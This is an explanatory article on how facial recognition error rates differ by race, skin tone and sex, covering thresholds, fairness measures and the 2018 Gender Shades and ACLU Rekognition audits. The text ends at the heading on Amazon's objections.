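# Differences in facial recognition accuracy by race, skin tone and sex

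## How a face is matched and where errors arise

Facial recognition software automatically compares faces in photographs or video to identify people. Takeo Kanade built the first fully automatic system for his doctoral thesis in 1973. Over the past decade, developers have moved almost entirely to neural networks, programs that learn a task from large numbers of examples. People use facial recognition to unlock their phones, airports to check passports and board passengers, casinos to spot banned gamblers, and police to identify people in security footage. About 131 million Americans use it every day, according to an estimate in the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026).

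Facial recognition accuracy differs between groups of people, and the largest gaps are in false matches, where a system takes two different people for the same person. False matches are more common among women and among people of African and Asian origin, though some algorithms are exceptions. A difference in an error rate between groups defined by sex, age, race, skin tone or birthplace is usually called a demographic differential. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms from developers around the world. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) treats this term as more precise than "bias", which has other meanings in statistics, sociology and engineering.

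### Analysis, verification and identification

Public debate often confuses three tasks. Face analysis estimates an attribute such as sex or age from a face, without identifying the person. Verification, written 1:1, compares two face images to decide whether they show the same person, as a phone does when its owner looks at it. Identification, written 1:N, searches a database of N enrolled images (the gallery) for matches to one image (the probe), such as a still from a security camera.

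Face analysis, which includes guessing a person's gender, has been confused with face recognition. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complain that critics of face recognition kept citing two studies of gender classification software that had not tested recognition. A gender classifier assigns a single image to one of its built-in categories, whereas a recognition algorithm compares two images, has no built-in categories for particular people, and usually has not been trained on images of the people it compares. An algorithm that labels a woman as a man might still correctly match two photographs of her, so the error rate on one task can't be used as the error rate on the other. Grother and colleagues still treat the gender studies as a warning that group membership can strongly affect software that processes faces.

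### The steps of a match

Facial recognition software first detects a face in the image. It then aligns the face by rotating and cropping it, typically using the position of the eyes, and shrinks it to a small square. The square may be only 112 pixels on a side, according to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a review by a US expert committee. Pores and individual hairs disappear at that size, so most algorithms ignore the scars and moles that a forensic examiner would look for.

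A neural network then turns the square into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. (Engineers also call it a template or a feature vector.) During training, developers give the network pairs of images and adjust its parameters, often tens of millions of them, so that embeddings of the same person become more alike and embeddings of different people become less alike. They don't specify what the numbers should mean. Once trained, the network can produce embeddings for people who weren't in its training images.

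The system then computes a similarity score, which measures how alike two embeddings are. One common method measures the angle between them. The system scales each embedding to length 1, multiplies their corresponding numbers, and adds up the products (*Contamination at the Operating Point*, 2026). The result ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means the embeddings point in exactly the same direction.

Vendors often convert this to their own scale. Some use 0 to 1, some use 0 to 100, and the National Academies mention one that runs from 0 to 19,000. A score of 90 out of 100 therefore does not mean a 90% chance that the faces match. A score has practical meaning only in relation to the threshold, which is the score at or above which the system reports a match. The threshold is specific to an algorithm, and often to one version of it, so an operator cannot safely reuse an old threshold with new software.

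In its simplest form, identification repeats the comparison for every image in the gallery and sorts the results by score. The system then returns a candidate list of gallery images for a person to review. The list may include only images that reach the threshold, or a fixed number of the highest scorers, however low their scores. Some algorithms use an index to avoid comparing every image, and the score they give two images can depend on who else is in the gallery.

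Errors can occur at any of these steps, and an early fault affects later steps. Grother and colleagues give the example of a camera whose field of view is too narrow, which cuts off the top of a tall person's head. Almost any later stage might then reject the image, and to an observer it would look as though the algorithm had failed to recognise the person.

### Four error rates

The comparison itself can fail in two ways. The network may rate two photographs of one person as too different, perhaps because they were taken years apart or one is blurred. It may also rate photographs of two people as too similar, even when both photographs are excellent. Testers measure the rate of each failure separately for verification and identification, which gives four error rates.

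| Rate | Task | Errors counted | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR) | Verification | Scores at or above the threshold | All comparisons of two different people |
| False non-match rate (FNMR) | Verification | Scores below the threshold | All comparisons of two images of one person |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | Identification | Searches that return anyone at or above the threshold | All searches for people absent from the gallery |
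| False negative identification rate (FNIR) | Identification | Searches that fail to return the right person | All searches for people present in the gallery |

The last column is easy to misread. An FPIR of 0.1% means that about one in every 1,000 searches of people who are not on the list produces a false alarm, not that 99.9% of the people flagged are the right ones. Suppose a stadium scans 20,000 spectators against a list of banned fans. At that rate there would be about 20 false alarms, even if nobody on the list came to the match. If one banned fan did come and the system caught him, about 20 of its 21 alerts would still be wrong. At an aircraft gate, where nearly everyone is who they claim to be, the same rate would cause few noticeable problems.

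Who is harmed by an error also depends on how the system is used. On a phone, a false non-match means the owner has to try again or spend a few seconds typing a passcode. Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* says that an iPhone requires the passcode after five failed attempts. A false match is worse for the owner, because it opens the phone to someone else. Apple puts the chance that a random person could do this at less than one in a million, and warns that it is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. If a system's FMR is higher for some group, that group's phones are less secure, though few of their owners would notice.

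At a passport gate, a false non-match sends a legitimate traveller to queue for an officer. A false match lets someone enter on another person's passport, and the harm falls mostly on the state. Border agencies also search galleries, for instance to find people who apply for a visa under a second name. In these searches, a missed match helps the person committing the fraud, while a false positive can lead to an honest applicant's detention or deportation.

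In a police search, a false negative means that investigators miss a lead to the person in the probe image. If that person was involved in the crime, the victim and the public are harmed. A false positive shows investigators an innocent person from the gallery as a possible match. Unlike a phone's owner, that person cannot try again, and may not know that a search took place.

According to the National Academies, investigators seldom apply a threshold in police searches, so the system returns the most similar faces in the gallery. Without a threshold, every search for someone absent from the gallery produces candidates, which makes the FPIR 100%, and a human reviewer has to reject them all.

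### What the threshold trades

In systems that use a threshold, raising it makes false matches rarer and false non-matches more common, and lowering it does the reverse. A threshold can eliminate both errors only if the scores for same-person pairs and different-person pairs do not overlap. The system's owner chooses the threshold, often on the vendor's advice, according to which error does more harm. Access systems use strict thresholds, and the National Academies give one false match in 10,000 comparisons as typical.

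To find the threshold for a chosen FMR, a tester compares many pairs of different people and ranks the similarity scores. If the target is one in a million and the test has ten million pairs, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. Ten unusually similar pairs therefore determine the threshold used for everyone, so it matters a good deal who was in the test.

### One threshold, two groups

Most systems use one fixed threshold for everybody. NIST gives a practical reason, which is that a system usually has no means of adjusting itself to whoever is in the probe. But a single threshold gives groups equal error rates only if their scores are distributed in the same way, and often they are not. (The reasons lie largely in training data and model design, a later subject.)

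Suppose, for illustration, that scores for pairs of different people follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 in group A and 0.5 in group B, so the system scores two people from group B as slightly more alike, on average, than two people from group A. Scores for two images of the same person have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups.

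| Threshold | FMR, group A | FMR, group B | Ratio, B to A | FNMR, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.9 | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 4.6 | 0.13% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.023% | 7 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.000029% | 0.00034% | 12 | 16% |

Although the shift is small and the two bell curves largely overlap, the false match rate at threshold 4 is about seven times as high for group B as for group A. This is because the threshold is far out in the tail of the curve, where few scores remain and a small shift changes their number by a large factor. A developer who set the threshold using only people from group A would report a false match rate of 0.003%, but the rate for group B would be 0.023%.

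Raising the threshold from 3 to 4 lowers both groups' false match rates but raises the ratio between them from 4.6 to 7. The ratio rises because group B's curve is e^(0.5t − 0.125) times as high as group A's at a score of t, which is about 4 times at a score of 3 and 6.5 times at a score of 4. As a result, group B accounts for a larger share of the false matches that remain. It still benefits from the stricter threshold, because its false matches fall from about 6,200 per million comparisons to about 230. The absolute gap between the groups also shrinks, from about 4,900 per million to about 200. Whether the inequality has grown or shrunk therefore depends on the measure, as the next section discusses.

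The owner could protect group B by raising the threshold for everyone. NIST recommends a similar approach, setting the threshold by the group with the highest false positive identification rate. In the example, a threshold of 4.5 lowers group B's false match rate to 0.003% but raises the false non-match rate from 2.3% to 6.7% in both groups. People in group A would fail more often when trying to unlock a door or pass a gate, even though false matches were not a problem for their group.

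Whether a separate threshold for group B would work depends on the group's same-person scores. If those are also 0.5 higher than group A's, the system separates the members of both groups equally well, and a threshold of 4.5 for group B alone would make both error rates equal across the groups. If the same-person scores stay at 6, that threshold equalises false matches but leaves group B with nearly three times group A's rate of false non-matches. In that case the system is worse at telling members of group B apart, and changing thresholds can only shift the disparity between the two types of error.

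*Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* (2024) describes a related remedy that changes the scores instead of the threshold. It subtracts the mean of a reference set of scores and divides by their standard deviation. If group B's different-person scores were the reference, a raw score of 4.5 in group B would become 4, the same as in group A. Both methods require knowing which distribution applies to the face being checked, and researchers often assume that this is known. According to *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026), most papers still report accuracy with a threshold tuned to each group, which hides the gap that a shared threshold would produce.

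Real scores do not follow an exact bell curve. *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019) describes one commercial algorithm whose different-person scores piled up at the lowest value it could report, and another whose same-person scores piled up at the highest. The exact ratios in the example, and their rise with the threshold, depend on the shape of the curve. If the tails fell exponentially at the same rate in both groups, the ratio would stay constant however strict the threshold. Whatever the curve's shape, the group with the larger share of different-person scores above the shared threshold gets more false matches.

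## How a gap between groups is measured

To measure how many more false matches one group gets than another, a tester has to sort people into groups, choose which photographs to compare, and reduce the results to a few figures. Two careful tests of the same algorithm can report very different gaps because the testers made these choices differently. An international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10, published only in October 2024, sets out how to measure and report a gap but leaves regulators and buyers to decide how large a gap is acceptable (ISO/IEC, 2024).

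### Group labels

Self-reported race is the simplest label to collect, but racial categories differ between countries, change over time and may not reflect how faces vary, as Howard, Sirotin and colleagues point out in *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021). Black Americans may have a different mix of facial features from East Africans, the Federation of American Scientists notes, so two studies of "Black" faces may not be measuring the same thing. Race labels also aren't always self-reported. In one NIST collection of police mugshots, someone else assigned them.

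NIST uses country of birth as a proxy for ethnicity in its identification test because its border and visa records don't list ethnicity. It selects countries with many photographs and little recent migration between continents, which excludes France, the UK and the US. It then pools the selected countries into regions. Pooling gives larger samples but hides ethnic variety within each region. Nigeria, one of the countries in the West African group, is home to Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and many smaller peoples. Because the selection leaves out the US and the UK, the results are only an indirect guide to errors among Black people born in those countries.

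Other researchers group people by skin tone, often with the Fitzpatrick scale. Dermatologists introduced it in 1975 to set doses of ultraviolet treatment for white patients, with four types based on how readily skin burns and tans. They added two types for darker skin in 1988. Gender Shades, a 2018 audit of gender classifiers, brought the scale into computer science and assigned skin types from photographs.

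At a Maryland laboratory affiliated with the US Department of Homeland Security, Howard and colleagues tested how well the Fitzpatrick scale captures skin tone. They measured the skin on the cheekbones of 345 volunteers with a colormeter, a calibrated device that lights a small patch of skin and measures its colour. The volunteers also reported their race and chose the Fitzpatrick description that fitted them best. Race explained 72% of the variation in measured lightness, while Fitzpatrick type explained only 48%. Among people of the same race, Fitzpatrick type was only weakly related to lightness. Howard and colleagues advise against using the scale to evaluate face recognition. Their comparison favours race somewhat, because all the volunteers identified as either Black or White, and the two groups' skin tones overlapped little. Race would probably predict skin tone less well in a more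 varied population.

Estimating skin tone from ordinary photographs is also unreliable. The volunteers had sat for many photographs in the same laboratory, with different cameras and on different days. The measured lightness of one person's face typically ranged over 38 or 39 units, three times the 13-unit gap between the two races' averages. The estimates became accurate only when the researchers used a single camera and corrected for a grey background, which raised the correlation with the colormeter from 0.45 to 0.92.

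A poor measure of skin tone can also make race look like the cause of a gap when it isn't. Howard and colleagues simulated similarity scores that depended on skin lightness, age and sex, but not on race. They ran a standard statistical procedure 1,000 times to select the factors that best explained the scores. With colormeter readings, the procedure selected lightness in 97% of runs and race in 17%. With lightness taken from the varied photographs, it selected race in nearly every run and lightness in only 29%, because race predicted a person's true skin tone better than the photographs did. A study that finds an effect of race "after controlling for skin tone" is therefore weak evidence that race itself matters, unless it measured skin tone well.

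ISO/IEC advise testers not to infer a person's group from the face image. A lens that distorts the width of a face, for example, could change both the similarity score and the ethnicity that a rater assigns, creating a false link between them. Testers should preferably record the label when they take the photograph. Self-reported race suits a test of whether a racial group experiences more errors, while measuring skin tone with a colormeter is more useful for finding out whether skin tone is the reason.

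### Which pairs to compare

Measuring a false match rate requires pairs of different people. Pairing them at random is easiest, but most random pairs differ in sex, age or origin, and algorithms seldom confuse such people. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020) reports that faces of the same race and sex share features that raise their similarity scores. NIST's verification test, described in *FRTE Demographics*, therefore compares people of the same sex, age group and region of birth.

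Pairing people at random can even reverse the measured gap. Suppose 60% of the people in a test belong to group A and 5% to group D. The algorithm falsely matches two members of A in 1 of every 100,000 comparisons and two members of D in 8 of every 100,000, and it never matches people from different groups. With random pairing, only 5% of the comparisons for a member of D are with another member of D, so D's measured false match rate is 0.4 per 100,000. The same calculation gives 0.6 for A. Group D appears to have the lower rate, although the algorithm is eight times as likely to falsely match two members of D as two members of A.

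The random-pair figures would be correct only for a gallery with exactly that mix of people. Rates within each group are more useful because an operator can combine them with the make-up of a particular gallery. They are also closer to what happens at a passport gate, where an impostor would normally carry the passport of someone of the same sex and a similar age. A full account also needs the rates between groups, since some false matches involve people from different groups.

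Even within one group, some pairs of faces are harder for an algorithm to judge than others. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* uses two popular research datasets. Racial Faces in the Wild contains the most difficult pairs within each ethnic group, whereas Balanced Faces in the Wild pairs people at random by default. An algorithm will make more errors on Racial Faces in the Wild, so its error rates on the two datasets are not comparable.

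### Summary measures

NIST's verification test produces 50 false match rates for each algorithm, one for each combination of five regions, five age groups and two sexes. In July 2022 NIST published a draft report, IR 8429, on how to summarise such rates. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, NIST found no measure ideal but favoured the highest rate divided by the geometric mean. ISO/IEC 19795-10 includes that measure and the Gini coefficient for three or more groups, and uses a difference or ratio for two.

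Suppose that four groups have false match rates of 1, 2, 4 and 8 in 100,000 at a shared threshold. If x₁ to xₙ are the rates of n groups and m is their ordinary mean, the three common measures are:

- Worst-to-best ratio = max(x) / min(x) = 8 / 1 = 8
- Maximum over geometric mean = max(x) / (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n) = 8 / 64^(1/4) = 2.83
- Gini coefficient = n/(n − 1) × ΣᵢΣⱼ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²m) = 4/3 × 46/120 = 0.51

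The double sum in the Gini coefficient adds up the gaps between all pairs of groups, counting each gap twice. Economists have long used the coefficient to measure income inequality. It is 0 when all groups have the same rate and 1 when one group has all the errors. Without the factor n/(n − 1), its highest possible value for four groups would be 0.75. Some papers, including *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026), leave that factor out, which gives 0.38 for the same four rates. NIST's web page describes the coefficient as the mean absolute difference divided by the mean. This omits the factor of one half, so applying it literally would double the result.

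The measures respond to different patterns, as four sets of rates with the same worst-to-best ratio show.

| False match rates per 100,000 | Ratio | Maximum over geometric mean | Gini | Largest difference per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 8 | 2.83 | 0.51 | 7 |
| 1, 1, 1, 8 | 8 | 4.76 | 0.64 | 7 |
| 1, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 1.68 | 0.28 | 7 |
| 10, 20, 40, 80 | 8 | 2.83 | 0.51 | 70 |

The ratio depends only on the best and worst groups. The maximum over the geometric mean is high when one group fares much worse than the rest, and low when one group fares much better. The third row therefore scores best on that measure, even though three of its four groups have the highest rate.

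Testers can also lower the Gini coefficient by merging groups. Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, give the example of three groups with 5, 5 and 10 errors, which give a coefficient of 0.25. If a tester combines the first two, the counts become 10 and 10 and the coefficient falls to 0.

An algorithm can do well on all of these measures and still be inaccurate. One that matched every pair would have a false match rate of 100% for every group, and so no gap. Öztürk and colleagues found a less extreme case when they asked AI models that take both images and text to rate how likely two photographs were to show the same person. They set each model's threshold where its two error rates were equal. The most accurate model, the only one specialised for faces, had an error rate of about 5% and the smallest absolute gap between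 ethnic groups, but its Gini coefficient was 0.092. A general-purpose model with an error rate of 34%, little better than guessing, looked more equal by that measure, with a coefficient of 0.059.

Howard and colleagues suggest plotting inequality against accuracy and discarding any algorithm that another beats on both, which left 9 of the 126 they examined. They also found a flaw in an earlier score from the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland. The score is 1 minus a weighted average of the largest gaps in false match and false non-match rates. False match rates are so small that their gaps barely affected the result, and over 95% of the scores fell between 0.9 and 1. By late 2022 the drafters of the ISO standard had deprecated scores that combine the two kinds of error, according to Vemury and Howard's *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates* (2022). The published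 standard covers them only in an annex. A revision has been under way since January 2025, according to *ISO/IEC AWI 19795-10*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN.

### Ratios or absolute differences

Ratios and absolute differences can give opposite impressions of the same results. NIST's 2019 study reported false match rates for some groups as much as 100 times the baseline. *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, published by the Security Industry Association, a trade body, counters that nearly all the rates were still below 1%. In NIST's tests on US mugshots, only 4 of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1% for any group.

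The best argument for absolute differences is that harm depends on how often errors occur, which a ratio doesn't show. In the earlier bell-curve example, a stricter threshold reduced false matches for both groups but raised the ratio between them. A buyer who ranked algorithms by ratio could choose one that makes more false matches in every group. According to Biometric Update, NIST's draft report recognised this difficulty with ratios when error rates are very low.

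The argument for using ratios is that a small error rate per comparison can become a large one per search. NIST (2022) gives a formula for algorithms that treat a search as a series of separate comparisons. For someone from group i who is not in the gallery, the false positive identification rate is 1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − FMRᵢⱼ)^nⱼ, where nⱼ is the number of people from group j in the gallery and FMRᵢⱼ is the false match rate between the two groups. If the gallery holds 10,000 people, all from the same group as the person being searched for, a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 produces a false positive in 9.5% of searches. A rate of 8 in 100,000 produces one in 55% of searches, so a difference of 7 in 100,000 per comparison becomes a difference of about 46 percentage points per search. For algorithms that search in other ways, testers have to measure false positives directly.

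The trade association's 1% threshold is therefore a poor guide to harm. It is a hundred times the false match rate typical of access systems, and in a search of even a few hundred people it would produce false alarms most of the time. The absolute difference measures harm better, but only if testers calculate it for the whole search or for a year of use, because a difference per comparison means little without the number of comparisons. Ratios are useful when that number is unknown, because the ratio per search stays close to the ratio per comparison as long as false alarms are rare.

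### Chance and faulty records

False matches are so rare that even very large tests may count only a few. In one experiment, NIST made about 3 million comparisons for each combination of groups, at a threshold intended to give a false match rate of 0.00003. At that rate, the expected count is 90 false matches, with a margin of error of about 20%. A group with a tenth of that rate would have about 9, and a count of 9 is consistent with a true average from 4 to 17. The real uncertainty is larger because the same people appear in many of the comparisons.

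Comparing the best and worst of many groups exaggerates the effect of chance. Suppose 50 groups had the same true false match rate and the tester expected 9 false matches in each. The highest count would typically be about 16 and the lowest about 3, a ratio of about 5 even though there was no real gap.

*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) accounts for chance variation by resampling its data many times and measuring how much a group's error rate varies by chance. One of the systems tested wrongly rejected 15.8% of users, with a margin of 5.5 percentage points, so its treatment of a group would count as inequitable only if that group's rate fell below 10.3% or above 21.3%. This guards against false findings of bias, but a system could reject one group twice as often as another and still pass.

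A count of zero false matches causes a different problem. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and the tester makes 100,000 comparisons, there is a 37% chance of seeing no false matches. The worst-to-best ratio and the ratio of the maximum to the geometric mean then both require division by zero. Vemury and Howard listed this as an unsolved question for the ISO standard in 2022. The Gini coefficient can still be calculated, but this means treating the group's true rate as zero, when zero errors in 100,000 comparisons is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 in 100,000. *The Critics Were Wrong*, by the Washington think tank ITIF, stresses that some of the most accurate algorithms in NIST's 2019 study had "undetectable" differences in false positives. A difference may be undetectable because it is very small or because the test was too small to find it.

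Faulty records can also create or hide a gap. If a database lists one person under two names, the test counts a correct match between the two photographs as a false match. Nine such pairs would double the measured false match rate of a group with nine real false matches, so a group with more duplicate records could appear to have a higher error rate. If photographs of two people share one name, the test counts a correct rejection as a false non-match. Group labels can also be wrong. About 0.2% of the people in NIST's identification gallery have photographs with conflicting records of their sex, because of typing errors or a change in what they reported. A man recorded as a woman adds male–female pairs to the comparisons between women. Such pairs rarely match, so the error slightly lowers the reported false match rate for women.

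## The first public audits of commercial systems, 2018

In 2018, two external audits, meaning tests by people who neither build nor sell the system, brought these gaps to wide public attention. In February, Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research reported how often software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ mistook a person's sex. The audit of Microsoft's software was not strictly external, because Gebru worked for the company. In July, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organisation, used Amazon's Rekognition service to search a gallery of arrest photographs for members of Congress. Buolamwini and Gebru tested face analysis and the ACLU tested identification, so their error rates are not comparable.

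### The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark

The public datasets that researchers used to measure accuracy contained few dark-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, cite an estimate that Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test of face recognition, was 77.5% male and 83.5% White. They labelled the skin types in two newer datasets themselves. In IJB-A, a US government dataset intended to be geographically diverse, only 22 of the 500 public figures (4.4%) were darker-skinned women. In Adience, a dataset for testing gender classifiers, the share was 7.4%. NIST had used country of origin as a proxy for ethnicity in its 2015 test of gender classifiers, but none of the ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean.

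A group that small barely affects an overall score. If a classifier misclassified a third of IJB-A's darker-skinned women and no one else, its accuracy would still be 98.5%.

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new dataset, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 legislators. Parliamentary websites offered photographs of known people under permissive licences. To get enough women, the researchers picked countries that ranked high for women's share of seats: Rwanda (first in the world), Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The dataset contained about 271 darker-skinned women, 318 darker-skinned men, 296 lighter-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men.

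Three annotators, including Buolamwini and Gebru, labelled each portrait with a sex and a Fitzpatrick skin type, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. The researchers then merged types I to III into "lighter" and types IV to VI into "darker", because someone judging from a photograph can easily be off by one type. The Fitzpatrick scale and ordinary photographs are both poor guides to skin tone, as the previous section explained, but the two-way split reduces the resulting errors because the countries' legislators mostly have skin tones near opposite ends of the range. All the Senegalese and Rwandan legislators fell into the darker group, and about 97% of the Europeans fell into the lighter one.

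In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through the three companies' services, which labeled each face "male" or "female". None of the companies had disclosed its training data or its accuracy on existing gender benchmarks.

### What overall accuracy hid

| Share given the wrong sex | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
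|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

(Buolamwini and Gebru define the error rate as 1 minus the positive predictive value, which is a different quantity. Their group figures add up to the overall figures only if each is the share of the group that the service got wrong, as the table has it.)

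Random guessing would misclassify about half of any group, so two of the services performed closer to chance on darker-skinned women than to their own results for lighter-skinned men. Yet overall accuracy ranged from 88% to 94%. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the benchmark but 61% to 72% of the errors. The gap would have been even harder to see on an older dataset, IJB-A. If each group's error rate had stayed the same, that dataset's mix of people would have produced overall accuracy of about 98% for Microsoft, 97% for Face++ and 95% for IBM.

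Splitting results by sex alone or skin type alone also understates the problem. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, little more than half its rate for darker-skinned women. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people, almost all of them women. It was as accurate for darker-skinned men as for lighter-skinned men.

These differences are too large to be due to chance. Microsoft's service misclassified about 56 of the 271 darker-skinned women, or 21%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. It made no errors on the 385 lighter-skinned men, but its true error rate for them could be as high as about 0.8%, so the ratio between the two groups' error rates is uncertain, though the absolute gap is not in doubt. Other classifiers show a similar pattern. One that Qiu, Albiero and colleagues trained on other photographs for *Does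 Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) misclassified 19.6% of the darker-skinned women in the same benchmark and 0.3% of the lighter-skinned men.

### Sex classification and recognition

Gender Shades left identification and verification to future work, but many readers took it for a test of face recognition. The New York Times headlined its article "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy", a claim Buolamwini and Gebru had not made.

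Qiu and colleagues tested whether errors in gender classification and face recognition occur together. They ran three gender classifiers and two recognition algorithms on about 127,000 mugshot-style photographs of African-American and Caucasian people, comparing people only with others of the same race and sex. When a classifier misclassified the sex of only one person in a pair, the pair's similarity score was slightly lower on average, so a false match was less likely. This makes sense if a woman misclassified as a man looks less like other women. Pairs in which the classifier misclassified both people usually scored higher, but they were rare. People with at least one misclassified photograph also had lower scores when two of their own photographs were compared, which makes false non-matches more likely.

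Most photographs that a gender classifier mislabels are therefore not the ones that produce false matches. Error rates for Black women can still be high on both tasks, and in this study too the classifiers made most errors on African-American women. Gender Shades gave good reason to test recognition software on darker-skinned women.

### Binary labels

Buolamwini and Gebru used two sex labels because the services did. They call this view of gender reductionist and note that the companies never explained whether their software was meant to detect biological sex or gender identity. The annotators relied on names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance, so an "error" is strictly a disagreement with the annotators. Wrong labels are very unlikely to explain the results, since about 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women would have to be mislabelled to account for IBM's error rate. Because the audit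 used only two labels, it does not cover how the services treat transgender or non-binary people.

### Skin type, country and photograph

A more serious objection is that skin type in the benchmark is closely tied to country. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose, while those from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in lighting. Poorer photographs might therefore have caused the errors, rather than darker skin.

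Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether differences between the parliaments' photographs explained the results by looking only at the 437 South African legislators, who included both lighter- and darker-skinned people and whose portraits had consistent lighting and pose. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Face++ misclassified 36.0% of the darker-skinned women and IBM 33.1%, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned women. This subset included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the true error rate for them could be as high as 10%, but that is still less than half the lowest rate for darker-skinned women. Differences between the photographs are therefore not the main explanation.

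The South African check does not show which feature of the women's faces caused the software's errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might coincide with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. Researchers at two technology companies then tried to separate the effect of skin colour from that of other factors.

*Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), by Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, mainly at IBM, tests how skin type by itself affects gender classification. IBM was one of the audited companies. The researchers made their own copy of the benchmark and digitally lightened the skin of its 212 dark-skinned women, leaving their other features unchanged. IBM's service then correctly classified 5 women it had got wrong, or 9 with a more realistic method of lightening. Darkening the skin of 296 light-skinned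 women produced no new errors with the first method and 2 with the second. Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin type by itself has a minimal effect. That is fair for the group as a whole, but 9 corrections would be about a quarter of the original errors, because the service had misclassified only about 35 of the dark-skinned women.

At first, hair length looked like a better explanation. Short hair was more common among the dark-skinned women (72%) than the light-skinned women (46%), and IBM's service was less accurate on women with short hair in both groups.

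| IBM's accuracy on women | Dark-skinned | Light-skinned |
|---|---|---|
| Short hair | 75% | 90% |
| Long hair | 92% | 99.5% |

But the gap remains within each row. If the dark-skinned women had had the light-skinned women's mix of hair lengths, their accuracy would have risen by only about 4 percentage points. Muthukumar and colleagues also trained classifiers on faces cropped to remove the hair, and these were still about 15 points less accurate on dark-skinned women. A further analysis of a simpler classifier suggested that it labelled faces female based on the lips, eyes and cheeks, including make-up. The researchers suspect that it learned a stereotype from the celebrity photographs used in training.

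Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, generated artificial faces instead of editing real ones. The researchers all had ties to Amazon Web Services, which sells Rekognition. They created 1,000 sets of eight faces that varied in skin tone, hair length and apparent sex, and had people rate each face because the generator did not always produce what they intended. They removed unrealistic and ambiguous faces, then ran two classifiers of their own on the 5,335 adult faces that remained. On photos of real legislators, both classifiers did worst on darker-skinned women, as in Gender Shades. On the artificial faces, skin tone had a negligible effect, while hair length, facial hair, make-up, age and sex all mattered.

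The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in this method. The generator was trained on photographs that were disproportionately of White people. It also tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a woman, a clue to sex that could have made classifiers look more accurate on dark-skinned women than they were. The study didn't test any commercial service.

The two studies make it unlikely that skin colour alone caused most of the errors. The audit's main result still stands, because the software got these women wrong even if the cause was their cheekbones or hair. The studies matter more for fixing the errors, since a developer who only added darker skin tones to the training data might leave out the features that caused them. The audit also covered a narrow range of people. It included no Asian country, and legislators are mostly middle-aged and sit for professional portraits.

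### The ACLU's test of Rekognition

In *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, Snow (2018), an attorney at the ACLU of Northern California, describes the organisation's test of Amazon's Rekognition. The ACLU built a gallery of 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs and searched it using public photographs of every sitting member of the House and Senate. It kept Rekognition's default settings, including a threshold of 80%, and paid $12.33 for the test. Rekognition matched 28 members to photographs of other people. Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, independently verified the results, according to BuzzFeed News.

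The 28 false matches among 535 members amount to a false positive identification rate of 5.2%, assuming that none of the members was in the gallery. The test involved about 13.4 million comparisons, so the false match rate was about 2 in a million, nearly fifty times lower than is typical of access systems.

Nearly 40% of the 28 false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. Gizmodo's *Amazon Accidentally Makes Rock-Solid Case for Not Giving Its Face Recognition Tech to Police* reported this as a 39% error rate for non-white members, which confuses the group's share of the errors with its error rate. If 11 of the 28 were people of colour, Rekognition falsely matched about 10% of the 107 members of colour and 4% of the other 428, a ratio of 2.6.

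If false matches fell on members at random, 11 or more of the 28 would be people of colour only about 1.5% of the time. But with so few errors, the true false match rate for members of colour could be anywhere from slightly above the rate for other members to about five times that rate.

### Amazon's objections

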